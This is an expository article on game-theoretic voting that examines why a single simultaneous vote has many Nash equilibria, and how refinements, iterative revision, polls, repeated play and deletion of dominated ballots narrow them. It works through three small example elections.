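# Choosing among the equilibria of a single simultaneous vote

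## Why a single vote has too many equilibria

In many elections, referendums and committee votes, everyone casts one ballot at the same time and the count decides the result. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people do, treats such a vote as a game in which the voters are the players, the ballots are their possible moves, and each voter cares about what wins. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, which John Nash defined in 1950. In a vote, this is a list of everyone's ballots in which no voter could get a better result by changing only their own.

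Game theorists have studied voting this way since at least Farquharson's work of 1969. A long-known problem is that a one-shot vote usually has many Nash equilibria, and in some of them every voter is worse off than necessary. Researchers have proposed many extra conditions to rule out the bad equilibria. Some of these conditions seem to assume that voters have learned from earlier votes what the others do, which is a problem if the vote happens only once.

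### Ballots, payoffs and pivotal voters

Osborne (2025), *Models in Political Economy*, sets out the standard model of plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. There is a finite set of voters and a set of candidates, and each voter has a numerical payoff from each candidate's winning. If several candidates tie for first place, a voter's payoff is the average over the tied candidates. The natural reading is that a fair lottery picks among them and voters care about expected payoff. Osborne also lets voters abstain, but the examples below don't need that, so we assume for now that everybody votes.

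A ballot profile is a list saying how each voter votes. Write *b* for the profile, *bᵢ* for voter *i*'s ballot, *b₋ᵢ* for everybody else's, and *uᵢ* for voter *i*'s payoff. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if, for every voter *i* and every other ballot *b′ᵢ* that *i* could cast,

*uᵢ(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(b′ᵢ, b₋ᵢ).*

Equilibrium requires only that each voter's ballot do at least as well for them as any other ballot would, given how everyone else votes. It doesn't have to do strictly better, and nearly all of the excess equilibria arise for this reason. A voter in equilibrium may have no good reason for their ballot, as long as no other ballot would be better for them.

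A voter is pivotal if they can change the result by changing their ballot, given the other ballots. When no voter in a profile is pivotal, nobody can improve their payoff by casting a different ballot, because the result would stay the same. Every such profile is therefore an equilibrium, whatever the voters' preferences. De Sinopoli and Meroni (2017), in *A concept of sincerity for combinatorial voting*, call this a basic problem of voting theory.

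Under plurality, a voter who switches from the leader to the runner-up closes the gap by two votes. So if the leader is ahead by three or more, no single voter can change the result, and none gains by switching. This is always the case when three or more voters all choose the same candidate. Any candidate can therefore win in some equilibrium, whatever the voters' preferences, as Osborne notes. De Sinopoli and Meroni make the same point for votes on several yes/no issues at once.

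Eleven voters choosing among three candidates can produce 3¹¹ = 177,147 ballot profiles. In 48,249 of these, the winner leads by at least three votes, so no voter can change the winner by switching alone. More than a quarter of all profiles are therefore equilibria whatever the voters prefer, and each candidate wins in 16,083 of them.

A profile with pivotal voters can also be an equilibrium, as long as each of them would dislike or be indifferent to the change they could bring about. The three small elections below include both kinds of equilibrium and will serve as test cases for every proposed remedy.

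### Three small elections

**The unanimous election.** Three voters choose between *a* and *b* by plurality. All three prefer *a*. All three vote *b*, and *b* wins.

Obraztsova, Rabinovich and colleagues use this case in *Trembling Hand Equilibria of Plurality Voting*, with a payoff of 1 if *a* wins and 0 if *b* does. It is an equilibrium because if one voter switches to *a*, *b* still wins two to one and the voter gains nothing. Emery and Wilson observe in *Iterated Regret Minimization in Voting Games* that under most voting rules in use or under study, voters who agree completely can all vote for the candidate they like least and still be in equilibrium.

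The bad equilibrium is fragile, though. Of the eight profiles, five are equilibria: all three vote *a*, any two vote *a* while the third votes *b* (three profiles), or all three vote *b*. A two-to-one win for *b* is not an equilibrium, since either *b*-voter could make *a* win by switching. So *b* can win in equilibrium only if all three vote for it, even though all three prefer *a*. Voting for *b* is also odd, because it can never get a voter a better result than voting for *a*.

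**The three-issue referendum.** *Negotiable Votes* (Grandi, Grossi and Turrini, 2019), which studies payments between voters, gives this example. Three voters decide three issues at once, each by majority. Each voter cares about only one issue and wants it to pass: issue 1 for voter 1, issue 2 for voter 2 and issue 3 for voter 3. They vote as follows:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
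| Issue 1 | yes | no | no | fails |
| Issue 2 | no | yes | no | fails |
| Issue 3 | no | no | yes | fails |

If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the three ballots are 100, 010 and 001, and the result is 000. Nobody gets what they want, although everybody would have if all three had voted 111.

The profile is an equilibrium because no voter can gain by changing their vote. On issue 1, the other two voters both vote no, so it fails whatever voter 1 does. On issues 2 and 3, the other two split, so voter 1 is pivotal but has no stake in either issue. The same reasoning applies to the other two voters. Each voter can therefore change the result but has no reason to, whereas in the unanimous election no single voter can change it.

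The three voters in the referendum also voted truthfully, meaning that each ballot agrees with the voter's own goal. The ballot 111 would be truthful for all three as well. Voter 1 votes truthfully by voting yes on issue 1, however they vote on the other two, so they have four truthful ballots. The same holds for the other voters, which makes 64 truthful profiles. All 64 are equilibria, because a voter cannot do better by switching to no on the one issue they care about. All three issues pass in 27 of these profiles, two pass in another 27, one passes in nine, and none passes in exactly one, the profile in the table. The trouble in the referendum therefore comes from how voters vote on the issues they do not care about, not from whether they vote truthfully.

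A related example from De Sinopoli and Meroni shows how much that indifference matters. Three voters each most want two of three issues to pass (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3, respectively), and for all of them the worst result is that all three pass. If each votes yes on their two favourite issues and no on the third, every issue gets two votes and all three pass. But this profile is not an equilibrium, because voter 1 is pivotal on issues 1 and 2, cares about both, and would do better by withdrawing a yes. A result that is terrible for everybody can be an equilibrium only if no single voter is both able and willing to stop it.

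**The divided election.** Eleven voters choose among *a*, *b* and *c* by plurality.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 3 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 3 | *c* | *a* | *b* |
| 2 | *c* | *b* | *a* |

Under plurality, a truthful ballot is a vote for one's favourite. If everyone votes truthfully, *a* gets three votes, *b* three and *c* five, so *c* wins. But six of the eleven voters rank *c* last, so *c* would lose a two-way contest against either *a* or *b* by six to five.

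Truthful voting is nonetheless an equilibrium. If one of the majority's *a*-voters switches to *b*, the count is two for *a*, four for *b* and five for *c*, so *c* still wins. No member of the majority is pivotal. One of the five *c*-voters could create a tie at four between *a* and *c* by switching to *a*, but they already have the result they like best, so they have no reason to switch.

Osborne, who calls elections of this kind "divided majority" elections, gives the general condition. If everyone in the minority votes for *c* and everyone in the majority votes for *a* or *b*, *c* wins in equilibrium if *a* and *b* each get at least two votes fewer than *c*. Here that means at most three each, so the majority's six votes must split three and three. A split of four and two is not an equilibrium, because one of the two *b*-voters could switch to *a* and force a tie with *c*, which that voter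 prefers to *c* winning outright. Six people can be divided into three *a*-voters and three *b*-voters in 20 ways, and all 20 are equilibria, although only one is truthful. In another, every supporter of *a* votes for *b* and every supporter of *b* votes for *a*.

There are also equilibria in which the majority wins. If all six vote for *a*, then *a* beats *c* by six to five, and each of the six is pivotal because switching to *b* would leave *a* and *c* tied at five. None of them wants that, even those who prefer *b*. The supporters of *c* cannot gain by switching either. By the same argument, all six voting for *b* is also an equilibrium.

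### Bad for everybody, or bad for a majority

It is tempting to file all three elections under "bad equilibria" and look for one cure. They are not bad in the same way.

An equilibrium is inefficient if its result is worse for some voters, and better for none, than another available result. The equilibrium in the unanimous election is inefficient because all three voters prefer *a* to the winner, *b*. The one in the referendum is too, because it rejects all three issues, which satisfies no one, when accepting them would satisfy everyone. Of the referendum's 64 truthful profiles, 37 are also inefficient, namely those in which at least one issue fails.

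In the divided election, by contrast, *c*'s victory is efficient. Replacing *c* with *a* or *b* would please six voters but take away the favourite of the other five, so no available result is better for some voters and worse for none. An argument based only on what all the voters would agree to therefore cannot rule out *c*'s victory.

The complaint against *c* is that it is a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses to every other candidate in pairwise majority votes. A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate. In the divided election that is *a*, which beats both *b* and *c* by six to five. Its win over *b* depends on the three *c*-supporters who put *a* second. Somebody who objects to *c* is siding with a majority against a minority. Many people will find that an excellent reason, but it is a different and more contestable one than that everybody could be happier.

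How contestable this is depends partly on how strongly people feel, which rankings don't show. Suppose each voter gets 1 if their first choice wins, 0 if their last choice wins, and some number *v* in between if their second choice wins. A victory for *c* is then worth 5 in total, one for *a* is worth 3 + 6*v*, and one for *b* is worth 3 + 5*v*. If *v* is below one third, the Condorcet loser produces the largest total. This comparison requires adding up different people's payoffs, which many economists are unwilling to do. Even so, a method that removes *c* from the divided election does not necessarily make the group better off in a sense that everyone must accept.

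### Refinement and selection

A refinement is an extra condition that rules out some Nash equilibria but may leave several. Selection means picking one of those that remain. In *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, Hillas and Kohlberg distinguish refinement, which responds to a defect in particular equilibria, from selection, which responds to there being more than one.

Hillas and Kohlberg give an example of an equilibrium without a defect. Two players each choose one of two options. If both choose the first, they get 10 each; if both choose the second, they get 1 each; and if their choices differ, they get nothing. Both choosing the second is a poor result, but a player who expects the other to choose it would get nothing by choosing the first. Hillas and Kohlberg are therefore prepared to call this equilibrium "quite self-enforcing", however unintuitive it looks.

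The unanimous election differs from this game, although in both the players are stuck in the worse of two results. In the two-player game, a player who expects the other to choose the bad option has a reason to choose it too. A voter who expects the other two to vote for *b* has no reason to join them, but also no reason not to. Hillas and Kohlberg credit the economist Reinhard Selten with noticing in 1965 that two players' irrational expectations can each make the other player look rational. The same thing happens with three people in the unanimous election, where each voter's pointless ballot is harmless because the other two are also casting pointless ballots.

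So a refinement has some basis for ruling out equilibria in the unanimous election, but very little for choosing between "all six vote *a*" and "all six vote *b*" in the divided election. Every member of the majority would lose by deviating from either one, three of them prefer the first and three the second, and it is hard to say what would be irrational about either. If theory is to choose between them, it has to do so through selection rather than refinement. The truthful equilibrium in which *c* wins is harder to classify, because no voter in it is acting foolishly, but the six who dislike the result fail to coordinate.

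Govindan and Wilson, in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, describe refinement as sharpening the definition of equilibrium with further criteria from decision theory. Osborne says he is wary of this because a model that considers only some equilibria leaves open what the others are like. He does assume, in some of his own models, that nobody casts a ballot that is never better than some other ballot and is sometimes worse. It seems fair to treat other refinements with the same caution, since a condition that excludes equilibria needs a better justification than that they are unappealing.

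### Three things that can go to a limit

Many of the proposed justifications involve a limit, in which something becomes very small, becomes very large, or goes on forever. Three different things can go to a limit, and only one of them is repetition, so an argument that uses a limit has not necessarily replaced the single vote with a long series of votes.

One method keeps the electorate fixed, gives each voter a small probability ε of casting a ballot they did not intend, and finds which ballots remain best for every sufficiently small ε. For the unanimous election, Obraztsova and colleagues calculate that a voter who expects the other two to intend *b* gains 2ε(1 − ε) by voting *a* instead. With a one per cent chance of a mistake, the gain is 0.0198; with a one in a thousand chance, it is about 0.002. The gain shrinks with ε but is never zero. Reducing ε produces a sequence of hypothetical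 elections with different error rates, and people vote exactly once in each.

Another approach considers what happens as the number of voters grows, when each voter is unsure what the others prefer. In Osborne's version of the divided election, any other voter has a 45 per cent chance of supporting *c*, a 30 per cent chance of supporting *b* and a 25 per cent chance of supporting *a*. Suppose the others all vote truthfully and there are more than about 320 of them. If one more ballot matters, the chance is then over 99 per cent that the close race is between *b* and *c*, so a supporter of *a* has a reason to vote for *b*. Again nobody votes twice, because an election with 1,000 voters and one with 100,000 are separate elections. Osborne warns that, depending on the parameters, the result might need 100 voters or a billion, so a theorem about the limit may have no bearing on any actual town.

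Research papers often use both limits, which makes the limits harder to tell apart. De Sinopoli and Meroni, for instance, justify their condition by considering rare mistakes in an electorate of any fixed size, then separately study large electorates built by copying a small one many times.

Some predictions rely on play being repeated without end, in one of two ways. In the first, voters keep revising their ballots in response to the current ones, and the prediction is where this process stops. In the second, people take part in the same kind of election many times with different fellow voters, until everyone knows from experience how the others behave. A vote held once allows neither the revisions nor the experience. *Equilibrium Refinement through Negotiation in Binary Voting* (Grandi, Grossi and Turrini, 2015) therefore lists as a merit of its approach that it applies to one-shot voting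 and does not rely on "limit behavior in repeated interactions".

Lacking the second form of repetition is a deeper problem, because that repetition is also one of the usual justifications for Nash equilibrium. Osborne offers an interpretation of equilibrium as a steady state among people with long experience of the game. Without that experience, it is unclear why the voters should be in equilibrium at all, let alone in a good one. Hillas and Kohlberg defend equilibrium without repetition. They suppose that all rational people looking at the same game would reach the same view of how everyone will play, and show that this view must be an equilibrium. That assumption is easy to accept when a game has one equilibrium, but a vote with eleven voters and three candidates has at least 48,249, and all the voters would have to settle on the same one independently.

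## Letting voters revise until nobody wants to change

Voters who cannot settle on one equilibrium by reasoning alone may be able to do so through experience, as Nash suggested in his 1950 doctoral thesis. The thesis gives two readings of equilibrium. One, close to the view that Hillas and Kohlberg defend, relies on reasoning alone. The other, which Nash called "mass action", supposes a large population of people for each role in the game. In each round, one person drawn at random from each population plays. Players don't have to understand the game or reason about each other. They only have to notice which of their options tend to do better, and an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that such experience no longer changes.

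### What experience can do

Suppose many people face the unanimous election repeatedly, each time with two new fellow voters, and a tenth of them vote *a*. Someone who votes *a* gets *a* in 19 per cent of elections, those in which at least one of the other two votes *a*. Someone who votes *b* gets *a* in only 1 per cent, when both of the others vote *a*. Anyone who compared these rates would switch to *a*.

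More generally, if a share *q* of the population votes *a*, voting *a* raises the chance of getting *a* by 2*q*(1 − *q*). This increase is positive unless everyone already votes the same way, so the share voting *a* grows until everyone votes *a*. The bad equilibrium survives only if nobody ever votes *a*, and then nobody can find out what happens when two people vote *a*.

The best case for letting voters revise their ballots repeatedly is that it explains how they come to expect particular ballots from one another, which the definition of equilibrium leaves open, and that it gives theorists a question they can answer. They disagree about which equilibrium is most reasonable, but they can calculate where revision ends from a given starting point.

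The classical refinements, including those based on trembles, need only a single vote. Dominance compares two ballots against everything the other voters might do, and the stability conditions of Kohlberg and Mertens concern small changes to one game. Research on iterative voting does rely on repetition, as does the informal view that voters are in equilibrium because they have learned to be.

### One voter at a time

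Iterative-voting researchers study a much smaller process than Nash's. Meir, Polukarov and colleagues described it in 2010 in *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting*. A fixed group of voters announce their ballots, which are usually truthful. Then one voter at a time may change their ballot after seeing the current count. If a voter can improve the result, they switch to the candidate they like best among those their single vote could make win. Otherwise, they keep their ballot. When nobody wants to change, the count becomes final, and the ballots are by definition a Nash equilibrium.

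Meir (2017) argues in *Iterative Voting* that most realistic votes are closer to this process of revision than to a one-shot vote. Committees hold straw votes, people log back into online polls to change their answers, and the media publish polls before elections.

A small change to the divided election gives some voters a reason to revise. Suppose one of *b*'s three supporters ranks *a* first instead, so that the truthful count is four for *a*, two for *b* and five for *c*. Either remaining *b*-supporter can switch to *a* and create a tie with *c*, and prefers an even chance of *a* to the certainty of *c*. The other can then switch too, so that *a* wins six to five. Nobody else can gain by switching at any point, so the process ends with *a*, the Condorcet winner.

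The process always stops if voters start from truthful ballots, all votes count equally, and either a fair lottery or a fixed order of the candidates settles ties. Call a candidate "in contention" if one more vote would let them win or tie. At the start, everyone who votes for a candidate in contention prefers that candidate to any other in contention, so the leader's supporters have no reason to switch. The leading total therefore never falls. Candidates who drop out of contention stay out, because nobody switches to a candidate who would still lose with one more vote. Each switch takes a voter to someone lower in their own ranking, so with *m* candidates each voter can switch at most *m* − 1 times. With *n* voters, there can be at most *n*(*m* − 1) switches, or 22 in an election the size of the divided one.

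Other starting points are less safe. With a fixed order for ties the process still stops from anywhere, but with a lottery it may not. Meir and colleagues give an example with three voters and four candidates, in which every voter's payoffs from best to worst are 5, 4, 3 and 0:

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | *a* | *b* | *x* | *c* |
| Voter 2 | *b* | *c* | *x* | *a* |
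| Voter 3 | *c* | *a* | *x* | *b* |

At the start, voter 1 votes for *a*, voter 2 for *b* and voter 3 for *x*. Voter 2, who gets nothing from *a*, settles for *x* and makes it win. Voter 3 then switches from *x* to *c*, preferring the resulting three-way tie between *a*, *c* and *x*. Voter 1 likes *c* least, so voter 1 settles for *x* too. After six switches, the ballots are back where they began.

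*Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2016), a later version of the work, shows that when a fixed order settles ties, there are no cycles if voters switch only to a candidate who then wins. Without this restriction, a voter may switch from *b* to *c* so that *a* wins, and such moves can repeat in a cycle forever. Votes of unequal weight, as at a shareholders' meeting, can also produce cycles, even when voters start from truthful ballots.

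Most other voting rules offer weaker guarantees. Lev and Rosenschein (2012), in *Convergence of Iterative Voting*, proved that revision settles under veto, where each voter names one candidate to oppose. It need not settle under Borda, which awards points by rank, or under rules between plurality and veto, in which each voter approves a fixed number of candidates. Meir and colleagues list further cycles that start from truthful ballots under the single transferable vote, Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs, though they note that simulations almost always converge. Surugue and Destercke (2026), in *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty*, extended several known convergence results to voters who have only a range of probabilities for the current scores.

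### Where the three elections end up

In the unanimous election, seven of the eight possible starting profiles lead to *a*. The exception is the profile in which all three vote *b*, which stays as it is. Starting from truthful votes avoids that profile, but all three then already vote *a*, so revision changes nothing.

The divided election stays at its truthful result, a win for *c*. The majority could defeat *c* if three of its voters switched from *b* to *a*, but the first switch would leave *c* ahead, so voters who switch only when doing so changes the result never make it. Meir and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that it can make sense to vote for a candidate who will not win yet if others may follow.

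*On Iterative Voting Outcomes in Plurality Elections*, by Mousseau, Surugue and colleagues, states as a corollary that a Condorcet loser can never win when voters start from truthful ballots and revise them. The divided election is a counterexample. The corollary does not account for elections in which no voter changes their ballot.

Every truthful profile in the referendum is an equilibrium, so a process that starts from one stops immediately, even if that profile rejects all three issues. When voters do care about several issues, revision may instead never settle unless the model is restricted further, as Kavner, Meir and colleagues found in *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty*.

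Revision removes very few of the equilibria that make a single vote hard to predict. If the winner leads by three or more votes, the process stops at once. According to Mousseau and colleagues, the proportion of truthful profiles that nobody wants to leave tends to 1 as the number of voters grows. Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014) state in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* that iterative voting does not solve the problem of too many equilibria. In their example, 100 voters split 45, 40 and 15. A supporter of the third candidate seems to have every reason to vote for one of the first two instead, but switching would not change the result.

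### Whether the winners are any better

Meir reports a measure of quality that Brânzei and colleagues introduced in 2013. They divide the truthful votes for the candidate who wins after revision by those for the candidate who would have won without it, and take the worst case over every outcome the process can reach from truthful ballots. The ratio is close to 1 under plurality but can become arbitrarily bad under Borda as the electorate grows.

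The plurality figure is less reassuring than it sounds. Kloeckner (2020) points out in *Cycles in Synchronous Iterative Voting* that a candidate who starts two or more votes behind the leader never receives a new vote in this model, so the final winner must have had nearly as many truthful votes as the initial winner. The measure also treats the truthful winner as the ideal, so *c*'s victory in the divided election gets a perfect score of 1. When *a* wins in the altered version, with four truthful votes to *c*'s five, the score drops to 0.8, even though *a* is the Condorcet winner and *c* the Condorcet loser.

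Revision does better by other measures. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (Kavner and Xia, 2021) used the voters' total utility instead. Their later paper, *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024), sums up the result as showing that revision under plurality improves average welfare but does poorly in the worst case. Mousseau and colleagues proved that if voters' rankings are random, revision raises the chance of electing a Condorcet winner when one exists. These gains come from elections close enough for some voter to change their vote, and Meir concedes that with many voters the benefit becomes negligible.

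### Polls and earlier elections

Polls can get around this because they may lead people to switch candidates before any one of them is pivotal. In Reyhani, Wilson and Khazaei's model, from *Coordination via Polling in Plurality Voting Games under Inertia*, everybody answers a series of polls. Voters answer truthfully at first, and after that each names their favourite among the candidates who could still win at some later stage.

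Suppose a poll gives *a* 40 per cent, *b* 29, *c* 21 and *d* 10. A candidate can gain supporters only from candidates with fewer votes, so *d* cannot win. Candidate *c* still could, because with *d*'s supporters it would pass *b* and might then gain *b*'s supporters too. If everyone takes the polls at face value and nobody has a majority, at least one candidate drops out after each poll, so a race with *m* candidates is down to two after at most *m* − 2 polls. With three candidates, this amounts to an instant runoff.

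Voters may also doubt the polls. Reyhani and colleagues give each voter an "inertia" between 0 and 1, which measures how much they distrust the polls. If a poll shows three candidates at 45, 30 and 25 per cent, only voters with inertia below 1/11 feel certain that the third candidate is behind the second.

In the altered divided election, with four, two and five votes, *b*'s supporters would switch to *a* as soon as they saw a poll. The original is harder, because *a* and *b* tie for second place and Reyhani and colleagues leave ties aside. The majority would desert whoever came third, but they can't tell from the poll who that is. Such a balance looks precarious, and Mark Fey showed in 1997 that equilibria in which more than two candidates keep their support are unstable when voters adjust their beliefs to polls (reported in Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer 2026, *Trembling toward Duverger*).

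Convergence is also easier to prove in large electorates. According to Weigel and colleagues, Fabricio Vasselai proved in 2022 that large electorates converge when voters all respond at once to their estimated chances of being pivotal, and he observed convergence in simulations of small electorates. In Weigel and colleagues' own model, voters allow for rare mistakes by others and usually settle after one poll, but they can also cycle.

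Polls can also make the outcome worse. Suppose the first poll shown to the three voters in the unanimous election, whether true or false, has *b* ahead by two to one. In Reyhani and colleagues' model, voters who believe the poll conclude that only *b* can win, so all three vote *b*. If they had revised their votes one at a time from the same position, they would have elected *a*.

The model also depends on people answering each poll as they would vote. A voter who wants *b* and knows that a poll is not the real election might name *c*, to keep *c*'s supporters from giving up and switching to *a*. Reyhani and colleagues suggest that people might answer as they would vote if they did not know which poll was the real election, but in an ordinary election everyone knows which count is real.

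Voters can also learn from past elections, which are harder to fake. Demichelis and Dhillon, in *Learning in Elections and Voter Turnout* (2010), apply learning to the decision whether to vote at all, where models with a cost of voting also have many equilibria. The same idea applies to the divided election. If the majority rallied behind *a* last time and won, its members have good reason to expect the same again, and *b*'s supporters have good reason to go along. The same reasoning would favor *b* if the majority had rallied behind *b*. Learning can explain how a group reaches one of the two equilibria, but the explanation depends on the group's past elections, so it doesn't apply to a group voting for the first time.

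### Imagining the revisions

To carry out the revisions in their heads, voters who meet only once would have to imagine the same starting point and the same order of moves, because both can affect the result. Suppose the three voters in the table now start truthfully, with one vote each for *a*, *b* and *c*. If voter 1 moves first, they switch to *b*, which wins and gives them 4 instead of the average of 3 they would get from the tie. If voter 2 moves first, *c* wins, and if voter 3 does, *a* wins. In each case the process ends after that one switch.

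For any number of candidates from four up, Mousseau and colleagues construct elections in which every candidate can win under some order of moves. They also drew 1,000 random elections for each of several sizes, with three to five candidates and up to 15 voters, keeping only those in which somebody wanted to move. Most had one possible winner, and about a fifth had two. In practice, then, the order of moves often doesn't affect who wins. It matters most in close contests, which are also the only ones where revising votes has any effect.

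Since the actual ballots are simultaneous, voters might imagine simultaneous revisions instead, but these can go on forever even in simple cases. Meir and colleagues describe an election in which *c* has two fixed votes, one voter prefers *a* to *b* to *c*, and another prefers *b* to *a* to *c*. Starting from truthful ballots, each sees that joining the other would create a tie with *c*. Both switch, so each now votes for the other's favourite and *c* is still ahead. They then face the same choice again and keep swapping.

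When the revisions are only imagined, the process also assumes that voters are short-sighted, which is odd if they can imagine a whole series of revisions. In De Sinopoli and Meroni's referendum, three voters each want two of three issues to pass, and the worst outcome for all of them is that all three pass. Suppose they rank the other outcomes by how many issues are decided as they wish. When all three issues are about to pass, any voter can prevent it by withdrawing one yes. But the voter who does so gets only one issue decided as they wish, while one of the others gets all three, so each voter would rather someone else moved first. The standard process ignores this, because each voter acts as though the current round were the last.

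Meir and colleagues propose a rule, Iterative Plurality, that keeps the revision process without repeated rounds of voting. Voters submit full rankings once, and a computer revises their votes for them in a fixed order. They point out that voters can still gain by submitting false rankings. The rule also brings back the original problem, because if all three voters in the unanimous election report that they prefer *b* to *a*, the computer elects *b*, and no single voter can change the result by reporting the truth.

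### Voters who look ahead

Even when the same people vote together repeatedly, repetition reduces the number of equilibria only if they respond to the latest ballots alone. In what game theorists call a repeated game, players care about all the rounds, and what they do in one may depend on everything that happened before. Such repetition usually adds equilibria. In the unanimous election, for example, the three voters could all vote *a* in odd years and *b* in even years, and none could gain by departing from the pattern.

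Repetition can even sustain ballots that are not in equilibrium in a single vote. Suppose that in the divided election five of the majority vote *a*, one votes *b*, and the minority's five vote *c*, so that *a* and *c* tie. In a single vote, the lone *b*-voter would switch to *a* and make it win. Suppose instead that the same eleven people vote every year without end, and all understand that if this voter ever switches, everyone will vote *c* from then on. Nobody could gain by departing from that punishment, because one ballot cannot change a unanimous result.

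Suppose the lone voter gets *v* from *a* and nothing from *c*, and values each year at a fraction δ of the year before. Going along with the tie is worth *v*/2 a year, or *v*/(2(1 − δ)) in total, while switching is worth *v* that year and nothing afterwards. If δ is at least one half, the voter does no better by switching, and the tie can continue year after year.

General results of this kind are called folk theorems because game theorists knew them before anyone published a proof. The conditions vary by version, but roughly, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average result that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on them. In the unanimous election, these results include every average from nearly always electing *b* to always electing *a*.

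## Deleting ballots that are never better

Voters in a single vote cannot learn from earlier rounds, but each can still compare the ballots they could cast. Some ballots are never better than some other ballot, whatever the other voters do. If every bad equilibrium depends on such ballots, rational voters can avoid those equilibria without polls, promises or experience.

A ballot *b′ᵢ* weakly dominates another ballot *bᵢ* if

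*uᵢ(b′ᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ)*

for every list *b₋ᵢ* of ballots the others could cast, with a strict inequality for at least one such list. The dominated ballot *bᵢ* is then never better than *b′ᵢ* and sometimes worse. The formula resembles the one for Nash equilibrium, but equilibrium tests a ballot only against the ballots the others actually cast, while dominance tests it against everything they might cast.

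If a voter gives every combination of the others' ballots some probability, however small, a dominated ballot has a lower expected payoff than the ballot that dominates it, so it cannot be the voter's best choice. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, describe the principle as considering all of the other players' options and ruling none out entirely. This principle suits a vote among people who have never voted together.

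### Votes for one's worst candidate

Under plurality, a vote for one's favourite weakly dominates a vote for one's worst candidate, unless the voter is indifferent between all the candidates. Duggan and Sekiya (2008), in *Voting Equilibria in Multi-candidate Elections*, prove this by cases. They hold everybody else's ballot fixed and move one vote from the worst candidate, *w*, to the favourite, *f*. If *w* would have won alone, the change can't make the result any worse for the voter. If *w* would have tied for first place, *w* drops out of the tie, and *f* either wins alone, joins the remaining leaders or stays behind them. If *w* had no chance of winning, the extra vote for *f* changes nothing, brings *f* into a tie or makes *f* win.

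None of these changes hurts the voter, and sometimes the move helps. If the others split evenly between *w* and *f*, the voter's ballot decides between them. If *w* is one vote ahead, a vote for *f* forces a tie.

When there are only two candidates, deleting the vote for the one a voter likes less leaves only the truthful ballot. In the unanimous election, all three voters must therefore vote *a*, and only one of the five equilibria remains. No voter has to know what the others want, or even whether they are rational.

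Dhillon and Lockwood (1999), in *When are Plurality Rule Voting Games Dominance-Solvable?*, show that with four or more voters and no indifference, the only dominated ballot is a vote for one's worst candidate. A vote for any other candidate is the voter's best ballot in some close race between that candidate and one they like less. With three voters and three candidates, a vote for one's second choice can also be dominated, if the voter prefers a fair lottery over all three candidates to a win by the second choice.

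### Voting as if one's ballot decided

A voter choosing between two candidates can reach the same conclusion more simply. Their ballot affects the result only if it is pivotal, so they may as well suppose that it is and vote for the result they would then want. Many models assume that people vote this way.

A recent example is *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2026), which studies a procedure in which a randomly chosen person makes a proposal in each round and a majority chooses between it and the previous winner. The society is a continuum of people, so no single ballot can affect the result, and equilibrium alone does not restrict how anyone votes. The paper therefore adds a "pivotal-voting refinement", under which each person votes as though their ballot determined the winner. Dominance would justify this assumption in a finite electorate. The paper does not claim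 that justification for the continuum, where the assumption rests on an analogy with smaller electorates.

The assumption also gives less guidance with three candidates, because a voter has to know which two are in the close race. A supporter of *b* in the divided election should vote *a* if the race is between *a* and *c*, and *b* if it is between *b* and *c*. They should not vote *c* in either case, but this already follows from dominance.

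### What one round of deletion leaves

In the divided election, after deletion the six majority voters can no longer vote for *c*, three of *c*'s supporters can no longer vote for *b*, and the other two can no longer vote for *a*. This cuts the possible ballot profiles from 177,147 to 2¹¹ = 2,048, but all 22 equilibria described earlier remain. In 20 of them the majority splits three and three and *c* wins, and in the other two all six majority voters vote for the same candidate.

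Requiring undominated ballots never rules out every equilibrium. This is easy to show when there are four or more voters and no indifference. For any two candidates, if everybody votes for whichever of the two they prefer, nobody votes for their worst candidate and nobody can gain by switching. This construction can fail when voters are indifferent between some candidates. Duggan and Sekiya give an election with six voters and four candidates in which each voter ranks a different pair joint last, so whichever two candidates are chosen, somebody would have to cast a dominated ballot.

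Duggan and Sekiya's own proof also covers indifferent voters. It builds an equilibrium much as iterative voting does, with everybody starting from a favourite and revising one at a time. Here too, the highest total never falls.

The leading total cannot rise forever, so it eventually stays constant. From then on, the number of candidates sharing the lead never falls, so it also becomes constant. After that, the set of candidates within one vote of the lead stops changing. Any voter who moves switches to the candidate they like best in that set and has no reason to move again, so the process ends in an equilibrium. No voter ends up with a dominated ballot, because each one either kept voting for a favourite or switched to a candidate they prefer to one of the previous leaders.

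The proof shows that a suitable equilibrium exists, but that equilibrium may not be good. In the divided election, it is the truthful equilibrium, in which *c* wins.

### Deleting in rounds

Voters who know that the others will avoid dominated ballots can ignore those ballots. Some of the remaining ballots may then be dominated, so the voters can delete these too, and repeat the process until no dominated ballots remain. Farquharson called this "sophisticated voting" in 1969. Moulin's *Dominance Solvable Voting Schemes* (1979) generalised it to other voting procedures. A vote is dominance-solvable if each voter's payoff is the same whichever of the surviving ballots are cast.

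Dhillon and Lockwood give an example with five voters and four candidates. In each round, every voter deletes all their dominated ballots at once:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst | Left after round 1 | Left after round 2 | Left after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a, c, b, d* | *a, b, c* | *a, c* | *a* |
| 2 | *b, a, c, d* | *a, b, c* | *a, b* | *b* |
| 3 | *a, b, c, d* | *a, b, c* | *a, b* | *a* |
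| 4 | *b, a, c, d* | *a, b, c* | *a, b* | *b* |
| 5 | *d, a, b, c* | *a, b, d* | *a, b* | *a* |

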